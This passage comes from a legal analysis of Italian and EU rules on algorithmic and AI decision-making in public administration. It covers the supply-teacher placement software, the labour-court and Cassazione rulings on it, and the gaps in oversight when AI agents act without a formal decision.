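The date from which Article 86 applies is less clear. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the Omnibus postponed, which suggests that the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But the right depends on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems, so it may not apply until December 2027. Until then, a teacher would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone, and Italian law already gives her other grounds.

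In December 2026, the court's 2019 principles, Law 132/2025 and the data protection regulation still set most of the conditions under which public bodies may lawfully use AI. ANCI Marche presents the AI Act as defining these conditions, but this is premature for most high-risk uses.

### The three layers compared

DARA, the Italian government's department for regional affairs, treats the AI Act, Law 132/2025, the data protection regulation, the contracts code and copyright law as overlapping laws that apply to its own AI projects, and calls for a systematic approach to them (DARA, 2026). The table leaves out data protection and copyright, and its last column covers only high-risk systems.

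| Requirement | 2019 judgments | Italian statutes | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowability | Authors, process, priorities and data | Source code and a list of tools in procurement; knowledge of how AI works elsewhere | Notice to the people affected; registration |
| Comprehensibility | The technical rule in legal terms | Information on the logic in procurement; explainability as a general principle | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
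| Imputability | A competent authority able to check the result | A person solely responsible | Overseers with competence and authority |
| Non-exclusivity | Human able to check, validate or overturn | Same wording in procurement; AI only as support elsewhere | Human able to override or stop the system |
| Non-discrimination | Correction of input data | Preventive measures in procurement; general principle elsewhere | Checks for bias in the data used to develop the system |
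| Full review | Court may examine every component | No specific rule | No specific rule, but logs for at least six months |

The judgments are still needed alongside the statutes. Full judicial review rests on the case law and the general rules on administrative courts, and neither Article 14 of the Italian law nor the AI Act has a real equivalent of the duty to translate a technical rule into a legal one.

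### Actions without a formal decision

The three layers protect people best when an authority issues a decision, but an AI agent can affect someone without issuing one. For example, an agent answering questions on the school office's website might wrongly tell a teacher that caring for her father-in-law does not count as hardship, so she doesn't apply.

There is no assignment for a court to annul, so the 2019 principles have little to apply to. Article 30 does not apply because this isn't procurement. The agent only gives information, so its provider can argue that it is not high-risk, and Article 86 applies only where there is a decision. The teacher may learn that she was talking to a machine, since the duty to disclose this covers ordinary chatbots too. Article 14 of Law 132/2025 also entitles her to know how the agent works, but it provides no remedy for the lost chance. She might claim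 damages for a breach of good faith if she discovers the mistake and can prove what the agent wrote.

An agent that chooses which schools to inspect raises a similar problem. If an inspection leads to a formal finding, the school can challenge it, but schools that the agent never selects have no decision to challenge, and neither do their pupils. School inspections are not in Annex III. If the agent systematically overlooked one type of school, someone would have to compare its selections to notice.

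The rules cover only part of Dario's case. He can challenge the ten-day deadline by challenging the final assignment, and the deadline should appear in the record that Law 132/2025 requires. If the whole agent counts as high-risk, the AI Act's oversight duties will also cover the email. If the office uses a separate agent for correspondence, that agent's provider may claim the exemption for preparatory tasks. The email, which is the most important step in his case, would then have no mandatory human oversight under the Act.

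Informal use is harder still to trace. In October 2026, Paolo Zangrillo, the minister for public administration, said that over 75% of public employees regularly use AI tools, according to a report relayed by Zazoom. An official who asks a chatbot to summarize Carla's letter may believe she graded the claim herself. Formally she did, but unless she records the request, neither Carla nor a judge will know that a model selected the facts the official saw.

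## What the rulings changed in practice, and the limits of litigation

The education ministry's next large placement system is the best available test of whether the 2019 judgments changed how the ministry behaves. Teachers sued over it for years, which left much more for a court to examine than an official's private use of a chatbot does.

### The supply-teacher software

One in five of Italy's 907,929 teachers had a short-term contract in 2020/21, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system*. The ministry fills many of these posts from provincial rankings called GPS (*graduatorie provinciali per le supplenze*), which it set up in 2020. At first, candidates usually accepted posts at a meeting, in person or through a delegate. Ministerial order 112 of 6 May 2022 replaced the meetings with software. In 2023, the union CUB Scuola put the number of teachers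 on annual supply contracts at more than 170,000, according to ANSA's *Cub scuola assurdo l'algoritmo per entrate in ruolo e supplenze*.

Candidates apply online and list schools and types of post in order of preference, before they know which posts will be free. Posts keep opening until the end of December, some because people turn down offers, so the software works in rounds. In each round it goes down the ranking and matches candidates with the open posts on their lists.

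AlgorithmWatch describes the fault that caused the lawsuits. If the software reached a candidate when none of her preferences was open, it classed her as a "drop-out" and ignored her when other posts opened later. An invented case with three candidates shows the effect:

| Candidate | Score | Schools listed | Round 1: one post, in Volterra | Round 2: one post, in Pisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 90 | Pisa | Gets nothing and counts as withdrawn | Not considered |
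| Fabio | 70 | Volterra | Gets Volterra | Already has a post |
| Giulia | 50 | Volterra, Pisa | Not reached | Gets Pisa |

The second round starts below Fabio, the last person to receive a post, so the software never goes back to Elena. With 60 points instead of 90, she would have come just after Fabio and got the post in Pisa. A court in Ivrea called the algorithm paradoxical and found that it penalised candidates with higher scores, according to *GPS*, a notice from the union UIL Scuola.

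Elena could have protected herself by listing every school in the province. But the software might then have sent her to Volterra, and if she had refused, she would have lost her place in every ranking for that year.

*Sentenza n. 18156/2026* (2026), a ruling by the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases, gives a more precise account than AlgorithmWatch, which blames failures in the code and the design. Under one clause of the 2022 order, a candidate who left out some schools counted as having given up those schools. Under another, later posts were offered to people ranked below the last candidate "dealt with". The ministry took the two clauses to mean that the order excluded Elena for the year. The software therefore seems to have done what the ministry wanted, and a programmer looking for bugs would have found none.

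The principle of knowability was of limited use against this fault, because the rule was in a published order. Before the order came out, the ministry's advisory council, CSPI (2022), had warned that candidates would lose later rounds in this way and proposed changes, but the ministry went ahead anyway.

In other respects the order improved on the 2016 transfers. It set out the steps of the procedure and required school offices to publish the list of available posts together with the results. It did less for human control, because it barred anyone from redoing the operations once the software had assigned a post. The Corte di Cassazione read this as stopping candidates who already had a post from reopening the round. Even so, the ministry does not seem to have expected officials to overturn many results.

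### What the labour courts decided

In one early case, a teacher held a post only until the winner of a recruitment competition could take it. The competition ran late, so the ministry opened the post for the whole year. By her account, the software then passed her over and chose someone with a much lower score. The Tribunale di Roma recognised her right to the post and awarded her damages in *Sentenza n. 1463/2023* (2023).

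A teacher in the province of Chieti got no post for 2022/23, although lower-scoring colleagues later received posts she had asked for when the procedure moved to another round. The tribunal in Vasto found the procedure unlawful but could not give her the job because the school year had ended. Instead, it awarded damages based on the ranking points she would have earned by working (Serra, 2026, *Sulle conseguenze della mancata indicazione dell'aspirante alla supplenza*).

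Other judges upheld the ministry's rule. When the ministry appealed against the Vasto ruling, the court of appeal in L'Aquila found the case law divided:

| Position | Courts |
|---|---|
| The procedure is unlawful | Vasto, Turin, Catanzaro (appeal) |
| The rule is reasonable and efficient | Venice, Asti, Messina (appeal), Rome (appeal) |
| The ministry misread its own order | Naples (appeal) |

Of two teachers with the same facts, one could therefore win in Turin and the other lose in Venice, even though the same software had treated them identically. The L'Aquila judges leaned towards the ministry, but on 17 October 2025 they referred the question to the Corte di Cassazione.

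### The ministry's defence and the new rule

The ministry argued that it could not keep going back to people it had passed over, because each new assignment would set off others in an endless process that would paralyse the start of the school year.

On 5 June 2026, the Corte di Cassazione rejected this argument. It held that a candidate gives up only the schools she leaves off her list, and that if a listed school has a vacancy later, the ministry must follow the ranking. The court found the ministry's reading unreasonable and contrary to the constitutional principle of selection by merit. It added, convincingly, that a computerised procedure can easily find the highest-ranked person who wants a newly opened post.

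By then the ministry had already changed the rule. Under Order 27 of 16 February 2026, posts that open later are offered to ranked candidates who have not yet received one from their list of preferences. The court said this essentially restores the 2020 wording. The ministry had started with a fair rule, dropped it when it automated the procedure and took almost four years to bring it back. After courts in Rome and Turin had ruled against it, the ministry repeated the faulty clauses almost word for word in 2024.

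The lawsuits probably contributed to the change. The ministry sent its draft to the advisory council on 1 December 2025, about six weeks after the L'Aquila referral. But the council had been asking for changes since 2022, and unions had protested too. One leaflet, Informazione Scuola's *ALGORITMO SECONDO TURNO Ulteriore vergogna* (2024), complained that the algorithm "never goes back". In CSPI's *Parere sullo Schema di ordinanza del Ministro dell'istruzione e del merito* (2025), the council welcomed the new rule as a remedy for unfair treatment. The first appointments under it were in progress in September 2026, according to AetnaNet's *Supplenze scuola 2026/27, la grande macchina delle nomine è partita* (2026).

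### Software as an employer's act

The supply-teacher disputes also raised the question of which court should hear them. One teacher challenged the ministerial order and "the algorithm itself" before TAR Lazio, arguing that the software was opaque and had produced a result far from her preferences. In judgment 8384 of 16 May 2023, the tribunal declined to rule on either. It held that the ministry assigns supply posts as an employer, not as a public authority, so the software was an act under private law and the dispute belonged to the ordinary courts.

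Marongiu (2023), in *The Legal Qualification of Decision-Making Software in the Management of Employment Relationships*, explains that jurisdiction depends on the authority's activity, not on whether it uses paper or a computer. The tribunal drew on a 2017 test from the Corte di Cassazione, under which the same program can come before both administrative and ordinary courts. A teacher goes to the administrative court if she asks the judge to annul a general administrative rule and her own ranking would change only as a consequence, but to the ordinary court if she asks the judge to establish her own right to a place.

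The result does not fit this test well, because the claimant had challenged the whole algorithm. Less than eight months later, in judgment 124/2024, the same section of the tribunal did rule on the substance of the supply-teacher rules. It found nothing unlawful in treating teachers as having given up any school they did not list.

The label matters because the Council of State took much of its reasoning from the law on public power. If placing a teacher is only an employer's act, the ministry can argue that Law 241/1990 and the conditions built on it do not apply. Marongiu answers that a public employer still owes its staff impartiality, sound administration and reasons for its decisions. The Corte di Cassazione partly supports this view, since it tested the 2022 order against the constitutional requirements of reasonableness and sound administration.

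The remedy also depends on the court. An administrative court can annul a general rule for everyone, while a labour judge can order the ministry to assign a post or pay damages but can set aside an unlawful rule only in the case at hand.

Some labour judges apply the 2019 principles anyway. In its ruling on the 2016 transfers, reported in La Nuova Procedura Civile, the Bari court adopted the Trani court's reasoning that transfers are private-law acts, whether the ministry uses an algorithm or summons every teacher to its headquarters. It then quoted the requirements of knowability and imputability from judgment 8472 and held that the ministry had to prove that its software worked lawfully. This is only modest evidence of a general practice, because the Council of State had already condemned those transfers.

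The Corte di Cassazione did not mention the principles in 2026. It had little need to, because the disputed rule was in plain Italian and the judges could interpret it like any other text. A labour judge reviewing the school-office agent's hardship grades would have no such text to interpret, and so would have more reason to follow the Bari court. Dario's case might well go to a labour judge, because transferring a teacher is also an employer's decision.

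### What the lawsuits achieved

The 2017 access ruling opened the transfer code, many claimants won posts or damages, and Parliament later wrote several of the court's principles into statutes. The Corte di Cassazione's ruling may help teachers in other pending cases, because lower courts usually follow its interpretation.

The ministry also seems to have become more open about its code, though accounts conflict. In 2022 the digital rights group Privacy Network made two information requests about the placement algorithm, and the ministry released full documentation, including the code. In *The Machinery of Government*, Huyskes calls this release unprecedented in Italy. However, AlgorithmWatch reports that when the Gilda union asked for the supply-teacher software, it did not receive the part it needed for a technical analysis and went back to TAR Lazio. Huyskes helped run Privacy Network's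 monitoring project and so had direct knowledge of the 2022 release, but a release can look complete and still lack essential files, as Gilda's engineers found with the 2016 code.

There is less evidence on other public bodies. Huyskes approached 35 people between 2022 and 2024 and interviewed 14, including civil servants, lawyers and contractors. One interviewee, who worked for a state-controlled technology company, said that the teacher cases had set a strong precedent and "created fear in administrations". Such fear can make an office test its software more carefully, but also say less about it. One large agency replied to an information request that it did not use algorithms, "only computer systems". An interviewee from the data protection authority thought that many offices buy software without realising that it contains an algorithm.

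### Who can sue, and for what

An answer like that agency's could prevent a lawsuit, because people rarely sue over software they do not know about. Even teachers who know that a program places them may not learn what it did. One claimant in Rome found out through an access request in February 2024 that the system had listed her as withdrawn in a round on 8 September 2022, according to Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza n. 12479/2024* (2024). Her case depended on that fact, which she learned more than 17 months after the round. If an AI agent asked one teacher for an extra certificate but not another, neither would have a reason to request the log.

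A successful claim usually helps only the person who brought it. The Council of State ruled against the 2016 transfers in December 2019, but the Bari teacher still had to file his own suit in July 2021 and wait until May 2023. In the Trani case, the court told the ministry to move the teacher from Friuli to Puglia even if that meant creating a surplus post. This spared her colleagues but left the rest of the faulty list unchanged.

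Courts decide whether a result is lawful, but they do not design the system that should replace it. In 2026 the Corte di Cassazione came close to designing one, because it could say exactly which candidates the ministry had to call next, and a programmer can turn that into code. If a judge annuls Dario's hardship grade as unreasonable, the office learns that one grade was wrong, but not how to change the agent so that it grades the next teacher properly.

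### The pace of a lawsuit

The teachers in judgment 2270 received their placements in September 2015. The table compares the timeline of their case with that of a hypothetical agent that takes 5,000 actions a day and runs on a model its supplier replaces every six months.

| Event in the 2270 case | Date | Agent's actions by then | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim order | August 2017 | About 3.5 million | Fourth |
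| Correction of the placements | August 2018 | About 5.4 million | Sixth |
| Final judgment | April 2019 | About 6.6 million | Eighth |

The placement program ran once for each hiring phase, so the number of errors did not grow while the judges deliberated. Errors from the supply-teacher rule did accumulate, because the ministry applied it to four school years before changing it. An AI agent with a similar fault would repeat the error every day.

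Courts can move faster. After the 2016 transfers, one teacher obtained an interim order within weeks. But she knew at once where the ministry had sent her, and her claim concerned a single placement. Someone who loses a post because of an unreasonable deadline in an email may need months just to find the cause.

Replacing the model also makes its faults harder to challenge in court. A court could still annul a grade from the first model, but proof that the first model favoured well-written letters would not establish that the eighth does. The office could truthfully tell the judge that it no longer used the faulty version, and a teacher who suspected the new one would have to gather new evidence.
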